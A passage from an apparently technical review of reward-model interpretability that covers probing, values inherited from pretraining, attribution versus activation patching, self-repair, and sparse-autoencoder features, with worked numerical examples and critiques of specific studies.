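Xu and colleagues also set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model to zero. Averaged over four layers, accuracy on a maths test fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, while zeroing random coordinates left it at 74.6%. In a further test at layer 2, zeroing the value neurons barely affected recall of facts. So the model's reasoning depends on these coordinates, though perhaps not on the value information they carry. Some coordinates of the residual stream have very large activations, and zeroing those could disrupt a model whatever they encode. Xu and colleagues call this a possible confound and describe the interventions as preliminary.

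### Probes on reward models

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied probes to reward models themselves. Their benchmark, MRMBench, covers six dimensions of a response. For each dimension, they froze the reward model and trained a linear classifier on the final hidden states of roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses, then tested it on about 1,000 more. The table shows accuracy on the easier version of the benchmark, which has two labels per dimension.

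| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 82.2 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 90.9 | 82.2 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 |

All three have the same accuracy on verbosity, and five of the reward models that Huo and colleagues list have exactly 90.9% on complexity. Different networks would rarely make the same number of mistakes on 1,038 responses. These classifiers probably gave every response the more common label, which requires no information from the hidden states. Accuracy on harmlessness varies much more between models, so it is better evidence that the models represent different things.

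The benchmark doesn't show how much of this information came from reward training. Huo and colleagues list an average of 75.2% for the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct baseline and 79.6% for GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B. But they had also trained their baselines on preference data, so the gap doesn't measure the difference between a reward model and an unmodified chat model.

Yang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison by testing a frozen gemma-2b-it with a new head. Using the chat model's existing hidden states, it achieved about three quarters of the accuracy above chance that plain training of the whole network achieved on Unified-Feedback, and about nine tenths on HHH-Alignment. These shares are for one small model, and they would be lower if training the whole network improved accuracy more.

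Huo and colleagues also compared probes at four depths in each of two reward models, and the top layer did best in both. In Gilg's chat model, accuracy peaked about halfway up. The two kinds of model may well differ because a chat model's top layer is used to predict the next word, whereas reward training directly makes the top layer useful for scoring. However, MRMBench labels describe single responses, so a layer from which a probe can read "harmful" or "verbose" need not encode which of two responses is better.

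The distinction between decodable information and information the score uses also matters for inference-time probing, another of their methods. For each dimension, such as harmlessness, the method averages the final hidden states of responses with similar labels to get a few reference points. If a new response is close to the harmlessness points, Huo and colleagues take this as a sign that its score relies on harmlessness. But the distance depends on every direction in the hidden space, and only movement along $w_r$ changes the score directly. An answer about pipe bombs could be close to the harmlessness points because of its subject, while its score depends mostly on its length.

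The distance is still useful for filtering responses during reinforcement learning. When Huo and colleagues discarded responses that were far from all the reference points, the policy's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%. Discarding the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%. The reward model is probably less reliable on responses far from familiar examples, which would explain the gain whether or not the score relies on the six dimensions.

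### Values inherited from pretraining

If reward training builds on what the base model represents, two reward models with different base models could learn from the same preference pairs and still favour different things. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this with one-word answers.

The method, exhaustive token search, comes from an earlier study by five of the seven researchers. A reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as a complete response to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The highest-scoring tokens are called optimal and the lowest-scoring ones pessimal. Comparing ranks instead of raw scores avoids differences in scale between models.

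The earlier study covered ten leading reward models built on Llama or Google's Gemma. The choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how much their token rankings differed. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

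In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues used lists of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (individual goals, as in "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, as in "family" and "friends"). Over 27 positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Over 27 negative prompts, which asked for things like the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. A general bias toward certain words would not reverse in this way, so the models seem to score the words as answers to the prompt. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

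They then found the same pattern in the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assign to the words. It appeared in both the chat and pretrained-only versions, so it predates instruction tuning and reward training.

To look beyond the word lists, they treated the difference between two language models as an implicit reward, $\log q - \log p$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the first and second model assign to a token. This gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

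$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p) .$$

For example, a junk token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9 but a weighted score of only 0.0000035. A plausible answer that falls from 0.5 to 0.1 has a log ratio of −1.6 and a weighted score of −0.48. On the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score among about 85,500 shared tokens for the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 tested pairings of Gemma and Llama chat models, with model sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

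It is less clear how these tendencies affect the reward score. A language model computes the probability of "Love" from the hidden state just before that word, whereas a reward head computes the score from the hidden state at the end of the response. The reward model therefore can't use the probability directly, so anything it inherits must be in the hidden states.

Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but the result by Razin and colleagues on reward heads suggests one. Training on one preference pair also changes the scores of other responses through their hidden states. Few pairs compare love with freedom, so both words get their scores mainly from training on other comparisons. The effect of those comparisons depends on how the base model arranges its hidden states.

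### How much preference data changes inherited values

Christian and colleagues also trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct, with identical settings and data. On the 77,000 pairs of the cleaned Skywork-Reward set, the gap between the two models narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps, then stayed roughly constant without closing. The Gemma-based model raised its ranking of agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its ranking of communion words such as "families".

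The gap between reward models built on Llama and Gemma shrank as the random training samples from Unified-Feedback grew from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, and it had largely faded at around 100,000. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

All of these models used LoRA, and training every weight might remove more of the base model's influence. One-word answers are also far from normal use. The earlier study found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, but those are still much shorter than a typical response.

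Two reward models by Yang and colleagues still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their text loss, which keeps the hidden states usable for writing text, may also have preserved the base model's values. Christian and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. It could be tested by training models with and without the text loss on the same pairs and comparing the remaining gap.

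## Which components write the margin and which it depends on

A probe can show that a layer contains information about a preference, but not which parts of the network turn that information into a score. Nadaf looked for those parts in Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM with two methods. Component attribution measures how much each sublayer's output adds to the score along the reward direction. Activation patching replaces a sublayer's output with its output from another run and measures how much the score changes. Attribution mostly picked out the last few MLPs, while patching picked out components in the first half of the network.

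### Splitting the score among components

Write $o_1$ to $o_{65}$ for the embedding and the 64 sublayer outputs that add up to the final residual stream $u$ at the last token. With $\tilde w$ for the reward direction after folding in the gain, and $s(u)$ for the scale that the final normalisation divides by, the score is

$$r = b_r + \sum_{k=1}^{65} \frac{\tilde w^\top o_k}{s(u)} .$$

Each term in the sum is one component's contribution. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, split the output of a text-predicting model in the same way and point out that the sum is linear only while the scale stays constant. The scale depends on all 65 vectors, so removing one also changes the other 64 terms. The contributions add up exactly to the model's score, but subtracting one gives only an estimate of the score without that component.

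A component's share of the margin is its contribution to the chosen score minus its contribution to the rejected one. Suppose that a network has only four components, that $b_r = 0$, and that the scale is 2 for the "Canberra" response and 2.5 for "Sydney":

| Component | Canberra: projection | Canberra: contribution | Sydney: projection | Sydney: contribution | Share of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
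| Embedding | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Early attention | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Early MLP | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Late MLP | 5.0 | 2.50 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.30 |
| Total | 7.0 | 3.50 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 2.50 |

The late MLP accounts for 92% of the margin. The other three components write the same amount along the reward direction for both responses, but together they contribute 0.20 to the margin because that amount is divided by a different scale for each response. Without this division, the margin would appear to be 4.5.

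Now suppose that the early attention sublayer copies the name of the city to the last token, in a direction with zero weight, and that the late MLP reads the name and writes the score. Attribution gives the attention sublayer only 0.10 of the margin, even though the late MLP could not distinguish the two answers without the name that sublayer copies.

Nadaf's formula leaves out this division, but the library's tests check whether the contributions add up to the model's score, and without the division they normally would not. So it is unclear whether the published contributions are in exactly the same units as the scores.

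### Late MLPs write most of the margin

For each of 200 pairs, Nadaf ranked the components by the absolute size of their contributions. The table lists the three components that ranked in the top ten most often and the number of pairs in which each did so. Layer numbers start at 0, so MLP 31 is the last sublayer in the network.

| Model and category | Most frequent | Next | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
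| Skywork, helpfulness | MLP 31 (199) | MLP 30 (196) | MLP 29 (186) |
| Skywork, safety | MLP 31 (198) | MLP 30 (197) | MLP 29 (193) |
| Skywork, correctness | MLP 31 (199) | MLP 30 (195) | MLP 28 (193) |
| ArmoRM, helpfulness | MLP 31 (196) | MLP 30 (139) | MLP 29 (112) |
| ArmoRM, safety | MLP 31 (193) | MLP 12 (139) | Attention 30 (101) |
| ArmoRM, correctness | MLP 31 (192) | MLP 30 (152) | Attention 30 (110) |

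The last MLP is in the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every row, whereas a component picked at random would be in the top ten for about 31. Nadaf concludes that, by this measure, the reward signal in both models is in the last three MLPs. That describes Skywork-Reward better than ArmoRM, where only the last MLP is in the top ten for almost every pair. ArmoRM's contributions are also measured along the average of its 19 objective vectors, not along the direction that sets its score.

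The reward-lens margin at any layer is the running total of these same contributions, so the counts are not independent evidence for the late crystallisation depth. Both measures are also sensitive to the size of a sublayer's output. A sublayer that writes a long vector will usually have a large projection onto any direction, and the last few layers of Llama models change the residual stream more than the layers just below them. Repeating the count with random directions in place of $w_r$ would show how much of the pattern comes from size alone. If the last MLP still made the top ten for nearly every pair, we could learn little about preferences from its position in the table.

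### Replacing a component's output

Activation patching compares a normal run of the network with a run in which the experimenter has overwritten one component's output. In the form called noising, it works as follows:

1. Run the rejected response through the network and save the output of one sublayer at every token position.
2. Run the chosen response, but overwrite that sublayer's output with the saved one. All later sublayers then work with the altered residual stream.
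3. Subtract the new score from the original score of the chosen response.
4. Repeat for each of the other 63 sublayers.

Denoising copies a component's output from the chosen response into the rejected one and measures how much the rejected score rises. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, so it needs no second response.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two components is enough to produce a high score, noising one has no effect because the other still works, but denoising one raises the rejected score. If the network needs both, noising either one lowers the score and denoising either one does nothing.

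They prefer both forms to zero ablation, partly because zeros tend to push the network further from its usual states. They also stress that patching traces only the difference between the two texts. Swapping between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds the components that handle the landmark, because the language and the type of sentence stay the same. Two freely written responses to one prompt may differ in wording, length, order and tone as well as quality, so patching between them traces all of these differences at once.

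McGrath and colleagues relate attribution and patching through the causal terms "direct effect" and "total effect". A component's direct effect is the change in the output when that component changes and all others are held fixed. Its total effect also includes the resulting changes in all later components. Attribution approximates the direct effect, and patching measures the total effect. In the four-component example, the early attention sublayer writes the same amount along the reward direction for both responses, so its direct effect is zero. Its 0.10 share of the margin comes only from the difference in scale. Noising the sublayer would make the late MLP write the "Sydney" amount, so the sublayer's total effect is close to the whole margin of 2.5.

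### Two rankings that disagree

Nadaf ran the noising patcher on all 64 sublayers for the first pair in each of three categories, and calculated the rank correlation between the components' absolute contributions and their absolute patching effects.

| Category | Skywork correlation | p-value | ArmoRM correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | 0.0002 | −0.282 | 0.024 |
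| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.042 | +0.125 | 0.325 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.598 | +0.075 | 0.556 |
| Mean | −0.256 | | −0.027 | |

Attribution predicted causal importance poorly, with no correlation between the two above 0.125. On Skywork-Reward's helpfulness pair, MLP 31 (5.60), MLP 30 (1.90) and MLP 29 (0.91) made the largest contributions but had patching effects near zero. MLP 0 (30.31), MLP 1 (11.53) and attention 0 (6.09) had the largest patching effects, but their contributions were unremarkable. On the correctness pair, three attention sublayers in the first half of the network had the largest patching effects: attention 11 (15.75), attention 9 (13.94) and attention 14 (13.03).

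Each correlation is based on a single pair, as Nadaf acknowledges. The p-values are calculated over the 64 components within that pair, so they are no evidence about other pairs. Neighbouring components also resemble each other, so there are fewer than 64 independent observations. Extreme values also affect the correlations. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the ordinary correlation is 0.42, while the rank correlation is 0.125.

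Nadaf attributes the disagreement to the network rather than to a fault in the tools. On this account, removing a late MLP's output can have little effect because parallel paths compensate, but later layers cannot recover what an early layer failed to supply.

### Evidence for self-repair

Researchers have observed this kind of compensation, called self-repair, in models that predict text. McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. When they replaced the output of one attention sublayer with its output from another prompt, a later attention sublayer often increased its contribution to the model's top answer. Late MLPs, which normally lowered that answer's score, lowered it less after the replacement. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of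 what the replacement had removed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour when they removed individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer. They tested several model families on ordinary text. Repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head.

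Backups can hide a component's importance almost completely. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied case in GPT-2 Small. In a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model predict "Mary". The gap between the two names' scores is originally 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight other heads take over. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as their individual effects would suggest.

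Researchers disagree about whether such backups switch on only when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most repair comes from components that always oppose an earlier signal, so removing the signal also removes their opposition, which looks like help. They tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. They gradually weakened the signal from the one or two neurons that carried most of the judgement, rather than deleting those neurons. A component that switches on only after a failure would stay flat at first and then jump. Of 81 later neurons and directions that the signal could reach, 68 instead responded in proportion to the change, and 52 of those opposed the signal.

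*Every Ablation Is a Dose* does not rule out real backups elsewhere, and other evidence suggests that both mechanisms occur in one network. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads one at a time from a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The combined contribution of the backup heads grew, while the opposition from other heads fell almost to zero.

Constant opposition between components would also explain some of the gap between attribution and patching. If one component adds 3 to the margin and this causes a later one to subtract 2, attribution measures the first component's contribution as 3, while patching measures its total effect as 1.

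### The last MLP has nothing after it

Only the final normalisation and the reward head come after MLP 31, so no later attention sublayer or MLP can compensate for changes to its output through self-repair. Its direct and total effects should therefore be nearly equal. If MLP 31 contributes 5.60 to the margin on the helpfulness pair, replacing its output at the last token with the output from the rejected run should lower the score by about 5.60, but Nadaf found an effect near zero.

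The Chinchilla results make this more puzzling. McGrath and colleagues found that attribution and ablation disagreed at most depths but agreed in the late layers, as expected when few layers remain to respond to an ablation. But in Nadaf's results, the most striking disagreement between the two measures is in the last sublayer.

The normalisation could compensate in principle. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it may account for 30% of the self-repair they measured, because removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller and the normalisation then magnifies everything that remains. Applied to a reward model, their formula for the change in score is

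$$\Delta r = \Big(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\Big)(r - b_r) + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta_{\text{direct}} ,$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the scales before and after the patch, and $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ is the change that would occur if the scale stayed the same. Take a score that is 10 above $b_r$ and a direct change of −5.60. For the normalisation to cancel the loss, $s/s'$ would have to be 10 / 4.4, or 2.27, which means that the residual stream would have to shrink by more than half. If the score were less than 5.60 above $b_r$, no change of scale could restore it. A near-perfect cancellation is therefore unlikely. Missing units are an equally poor explanation, since the three largest contributions add up to 8.41, which is close to the average helpfulness margin of 6.4.

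A more ordinary explanation is the way the library handles responses of different lengths. It copies the saved outputs position by position from the start and stops at the end of the shorter text. If the rejected response has 40 tokens and the chosen one has 50, the last 10 positions of the chosen run keep their original outputs. The reward head reads only the final position, and no information moves between positions after MLP 31, so patching that layer's output at the first 40 positions has no effect on the score.

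The same gap would weaken the patches at other late layers. A change that MLP 30 makes at earlier positions can reach the last token only through attention 31, while one that MLP 0 makes can reach it through 31 attention sublayers. Patching effects would then shrink with depth, whatever the responses contained. Since contributions grow with depth, patching effects and contributions would be negatively correlated even in a network without redundancy.

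Attribution also covers less of the text than patching does. It uses outputs only at the last token, which is the same marker in both responses, so the first MLP contributes almost nothing to the margin there. Patching replaces that MLP's output at every shared position, including at the words that differ between the responses.

Whether this explains the helpfulness result depends on which of its two responses is longer. If the rejected one is longer, the patch reaches the last token, but it inserts an output from the middle of the rejected response. It is also possible that 5.60 is the last MLP's contribution to the chosen score rather than to the margin. The MLP might then add almost as much to the rejected score, and swapping the two outputs would change little. This is less likely because the library ranks by contribution to the margin by default.

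### Effects larger than the margin

A separate problem is that the large effects of early layers exceed the average margin. A noising patch that replaced everything relevant to the preference, and nothing else, would change the chosen response's score to the rejected response's score, so the change would equal the margin. Patching MLP 0 moved the score by 30.31, nearly five times the average helpfulness margin on Skywork-Reward. The library reports a fall in score as positive, so on a pair with an average margin, the patched run would score about 24 below the rejected response. Patching attention 11 had an effect of 15.75, which is 3.5 times the average correctness margin.

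These figures suggest that the patch does more than replace a good answer with a bad one. Suppose the chosen response begins "The capital is Canberra" and the rejected one "I think it's Sydney". The network then receives the embedding of "capital" together with the first MLP's output for "think", and there is a similar mismatch at almost every later position. No real text produces this combination. A reward model trained on fluent responses could easily give it a very low score, as it might a garbled sentence.

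*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily patching can put a network into a state that normal inputs don't produce. If a network's normal states fill a disc with a radius of 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. The paper proves that patching coordinates eventually leaves the normal region for almost any shape, and it measures such departures for three popular kinds of intervention. These departures are harmless if they don't affect later layers, but misleading if they activate pathways that normal inputs leave inactive, because the experimenter then measures the effect of those pathways instead. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching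 in Language Models* (2023) also gives tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a prompt cause abnormal behaviour.

An effect larger than the margin can occur without scrambling. If one component adds 30 to the margin and others subtract 24, for a net of 6, replacing the first alone could correctly change the score by 30. But the first MLP writes almost nothing along the reward direction at the last token, so such large terms would have to arise later in the model. Nothing in the attribution results for this pair suggests terms of that size.

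Nadaf's library includes a check for abnormal states, but the reported effects come from the plain patcher. The check measures a patched output's distance from the average normal output, in units that account for the spread of normal outputs, and flags distances above 2. In 4,096 dimensions, an ordinary Gaussian vector is about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ such units from the average, so without rescaling, a threshold of 2 would flag nearly everything. The library then labels a flagged component's effect spurious if that effect is at least a tenth of the margin, which would also mislabel the effects of important components.

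### A matched-pair experiment

Pairs whose responses differ by a single token could distinguish between the redundancy and mismatched-text explanations. The documentation for Nadaf's library includes such a pair, in which the prompt "What is 2+2?" is answered with "2+2 equals 4." and "2+2 equals 5." Every position lines up, the patch always reaches the last token, and the text before the differing digit is identical. Ahmad and colleagues built their true and false statements on the same principle. *transformer_lens.patching*, a documentation page for TransformerLens, the standard interpretability library for text-predicting models, also notes that patching works much better when both prompts have the same number of tokens.

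A useful version would take a few hundred such pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and calculate each component's properly scaled share of the margin. It would then run noising and denoising twice, once at all positions and once at the last token only. MLP 31 provides a check, because its effect at the last token must match its share of the margin apart from the change of scale. A mismatch would mean a mistake in the code or the units.

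The other late MLPs can separate the explanations:

| Measurement | Expected if redundancy is the cause | Expected if mismatched text is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Noising MLP 29 or 30 at the last token | Effect well below its share of the margin | Effect close to its share |
| Noising several late MLPs together | Much more than the sum of the separate effects | About the sum |
| Noising MLP 0 between two paraphrases with equal scores | Little change in score | Large change in score |

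The paraphrase test deliberately uses unmatched texts. Since the model scores the two responses equally, a patch that transferred only preference information would leave the score almost unchanged. If patching the first MLP still moved the score by 20 or 30, most of the 30.31 in Nadaf's experiment would have nothing to do with preference.

If the late MLPs have backups, the method of Gong and colleagues could find them. It measures the effect of removing each component, both with the primary components present and with them removed, and ranks components by how much the effect grows. In the GPT-2 example, the method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the growth was specific to the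 heads that the backups replace.

Patching all 64 sublayers takes about 30 minutes per pair on one A100 processor, so the full experiment on 200 pairs would take around 100 hours for each setting. Noising only MLP 31 on the existing 695 pairs would be a much faster start. If the effect were zero whenever the rejected response was shorter, and close to MLP 31's share of the margin when the two lengths matched, copying by position would explain the most surprising part of Nadaf's result.

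Pairs that differ by one token mostly test factual correctness, because helpfulness and tone usually depend on many words. To test those qualities, researchers would need pairs with the same length and structure but several changed words, which would partly reintroduce the mismatch that matched pairs remove.

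## Breaking the score into sparse features

Component attribution only measures the contributions of whole sublayers. If MLP 31 adds 5.6 to a margin, we don't know whether the increase came from a correct fact, a polite tone or a bulleted list, because one sublayer can write information about all of these into the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a hidden state into smaller parts, called features, in the hope that each one corresponds to something a person can name.

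### From hidden state to features and back

An SAE is a small separate network that learns to copy the hidden states of the model under study. It relies on the assumption that a network represents many more concepts than it has coordinates, but that only a few of them apply to any one text. The version in Nadaf's library, which several of the studies below also use, has three steps:

1. An encoder matrix turns the hidden state $h$ into one number per feature. There are many more features than coordinates, for example 16,384 features for 2,048 coordinates.
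2. The SAE keeps only the $k$ largest numbers, for example 64, and sets the rest to zero. The result is a list of activations $f_i$, nearly all of them zero.
3. Each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$ of length 1. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation, adds up the results, and adds a constant vector $b$.

The output is a reconstruction of the hidden state:

$$\hat h = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b .$$

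Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the constant to minimize $\|h - \hat h\|^2$ over many hidden states. It doesn't assign meanings to the features, so researchers label each feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it is most active, or have a language model do so.

### The score as a sum over features

Let $\varepsilon = h_{\text{final}} - \hat h$ be the reconstruction error. Substituting $h_{\text{final}} = \hat h + \varepsilon$ into the reward head's formula gives

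$$r = \sum_i f_i\,(w_r^\top d_i) + w_r^\top b + b_r + w_r^\top \varepsilon .$$

Each feature contributes its activation times its alignment, $w_r^\top d_i$. The alignment is the same for every response, and the activation varies. The constants cancel in the margin, which leaves

$$m = \sum_i (f_i^{c} - f_i^{r})\,(w_r^\top d_i) + w_r^\top(\varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_r) ,$$

where $c$ and $r$ mark the chosen and rejected responses. A feature affects the margin only if it fires more strongly on one response than on the other and its direction is not at right angles to $w_r$.

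Suppose that the chosen response is "The capital is Canberra", the rejected one is "I think it's Sydney", and three features are active:

| | Alignment | Canberra: activation | Canberra: contribution | Sydney: activation | Sydney: contribution | Share of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fact | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Full sentence | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Doubt | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
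| Constants | | | 0.6 | | 0.6 | 0 |
| Reconstruction error | | | −0.1 | | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 3.5 | | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The full-sentence feature raises both scores a lot but barely changes the margin. The doubt feature is inactive on the chosen response but widens the margin by 0.6 by lowering the rejected response's score.

Nadaf leaves the error term out of the formula but notes that SAEs are lossy. The effect of this error on the score depends on its direction. In Skywork-Reward, the normalised final state has length 64 before the gain, and Nadaf's concept experiment implies that $w_r$ has a length of about 2.9. An SAE that captured 95% of the squared length would leave an error of length 14. That error would typically change the score by about 0.65 if it pointed in a random direction, but by about 41 if it pointed along $w_r$. The training loss weights errors in all directions equally,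 so a good reconstruction does not guarantee an accurate score.

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu et al., 2026) measured this error in units of score. The study applied SAEs already trained on the base model Llama-3.1-8B to reward models built on it, and compared the scores before and after replacing the hidden states with reconstructions. At layers 0 to 9 the score changed by between 0.65 and 1.14, while Skywork-Reward's average margins run from 4.5 to 9.4. Part of the error should cancel in the margin if it shifts both responses' scores in the same direction. Above layer 9 the reconstructions became much worse and the change in score became erratic, probably because reward training had altered the later layers more.

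### Why earlier layers need interventions

The formula applies directly only to the vector that the reward head multiplies. For an SAE trained on the residual stream just before the final normalisation, the formula works once you fold in the gain and divide by each response's scale. It fails at layer 12 because a feature with zero alignment can still change the score through later sublayers.

Nadaf presents $w_r^\top d_i$ as each feature's reward contribution for an SAE trained at any chosen layer. Below the last layer, that number is only the feature's direct effect. To measure its total effect, researchers subtract $f_i d_i$ from the hidden state, run the remaining layers again and record the change in score. This leaves the reconstruction error in place, so the result reflects only the removed feature. Doing it for tens of thousands of features is slow, but a gradient gives an estimate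 for all of them at once:

$$\Delta r \approx -f_i\,(g^\top d_i) ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the hidden state at that layer. The gradient plays the part that $w_r$ plays at the end of the network, except that it differs from one response to the next.

The exact formula requires an SAE at the last layer. SAEs trained on a base model work badly there, so researchers have to train one on the reward model itself. Nadaf estimates that this takes 8 to 24 hours per layer on one A100 processor.

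### A preference model built on GPT-J

An informal study posted on an online forum in 2024 combined the gradient estimate with actually removing features. The researchers examined a preference model (another name for a reward model) with about 7 billion parameters, built on the open model GPT-J and trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. They trained SAEs at six layers, each with about 32,000 features. From about 155,000 preference pairs, they took the 2,000 with the largest score differences. They then used gradients to estimate every feature's effect and removed each of the 300 most promising features in turn.

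One feature fired on "I don't know". In one pair, removing it raised the chosen response's score from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected response's score unchanged, because the feature was not active in that response. Other features lowered the score for web addresses and repeated text, or raised it for phrases such as "You're right" and "I stand corrected".

The researchers then wrote new responses to test each label. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about France's capital raised its score. A made-up web address scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. Removing the matching features reduced these score differences but often didn't eliminate them, so other features must have contributed.

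Readers objected that the model was a poor example. Its average margin was only 1.04 over the whole dataset, or 1.36 over the part it had trained on. The "I don't know" feature changed one score by 1.23, about as much as the average margin, but this may reflect the model's weakness more than how reward models work in general. The test phrases were also unlike most responses in the training data, and the model might use better criteria on familiar text. Another reader asked whether SAEs were needed, since developers already find cues such as length by reading high-scoring responses and editing them. The reply was that an edit often changes several things at once. For example, shortening a response may also remove its final full stop, and the features can reveal such side effects.

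### Safety features and altered training data

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs. They fitted an SAE to the hidden states three quarters of the way up each network, first on general text and then on the last token of each sentence in the preference data.

To find safety features, they added up each feature's activations over all the chosen responses ($h_i^+$) and all the rejected ones ($h_i^-$), and ranked the features by the size of

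$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C} .$$

The constant $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features, and it stops rare features from ranking high by chance. With $C = 100$, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4, while a feature with totals of 3 and 1 has the same ratio but scores only 0.02. GPT-4o then rated the top features for their relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 with the highest rating.

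They tested the features by changing the training data. For each preference pair, they calculated how much more the chosen response activated the safe features, and how much less it activated the unsafe ones, than the rejected response did. They swapped the labels of the pairs with the highest values and trained new reward models on the altered data. For comparison, they also trained models on data in which they had picked the pairs to swap at random or by margin. The table gives the models' accuracy on RewardBench.

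| Pairs with swapped labels | 1B safety | 1B chat | 3B safety | 3B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 5%, at random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 5%, by margin | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| 5%, by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Swapping pairs selected by safety features lowered safety accuracy the most and did not lower chat accuracy. Swapping even 0.5% of the pairs, about 500, lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy by 9 points. Swapping 5% of the pairs based on GPT-4o-mini's ratings left safety accuracy at 91.9%, so the features identified influential pairs that the ratings missed.

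The reverse test gave smaller effects. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest values raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% on the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% on the larger one. These gains are hard to separate from noise, since the paper reports two different accuracies, 95.95% and 94.83%, for the larger model with 8% of pairs removed.

Both tests show that the features carry information about which pairs teach safety, but not that the original reward model uses them in its scores, because both tests involved training new models on the altered data. A classifier that only recognised refusals might have selected many of the same pairs.

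Shi and colleagues multiplied the activation of one refusal-related feature in the reward model by five. The scores of chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 on 20 safety pairs and 0.02 on 20 chat pairs. If the effect is proportional to the activation, the feature normally adds about a quarter of the safety increase, or 0.26, to a chosen response's score in a safety pair. The near-zero change on chat pairs is weak evidence that the feature is specialised, because it may have been inactive there, and multiplying an inactive feature by five changes nothing. The experiment tested only this feature and did not compare it with a random one.

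### Reward models with features built in

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, removed the reconstruction error by making the features part of the reward model. Their design, SARM, starts with an SAE trained on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model. They then discard all the layers above it as well as the SAE's decoder, freeze the encoder, and put a linear head on the activations:

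$$r = \sum_i f_i\, w_i .$$

They train the head and the remaining layers with the Bradley-Terry loss on the cleaned Skywork-Reward dataset. Only the features reach the head, so the score is exactly a sum over them. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 65,536 features, and at most 192 are active for any response.

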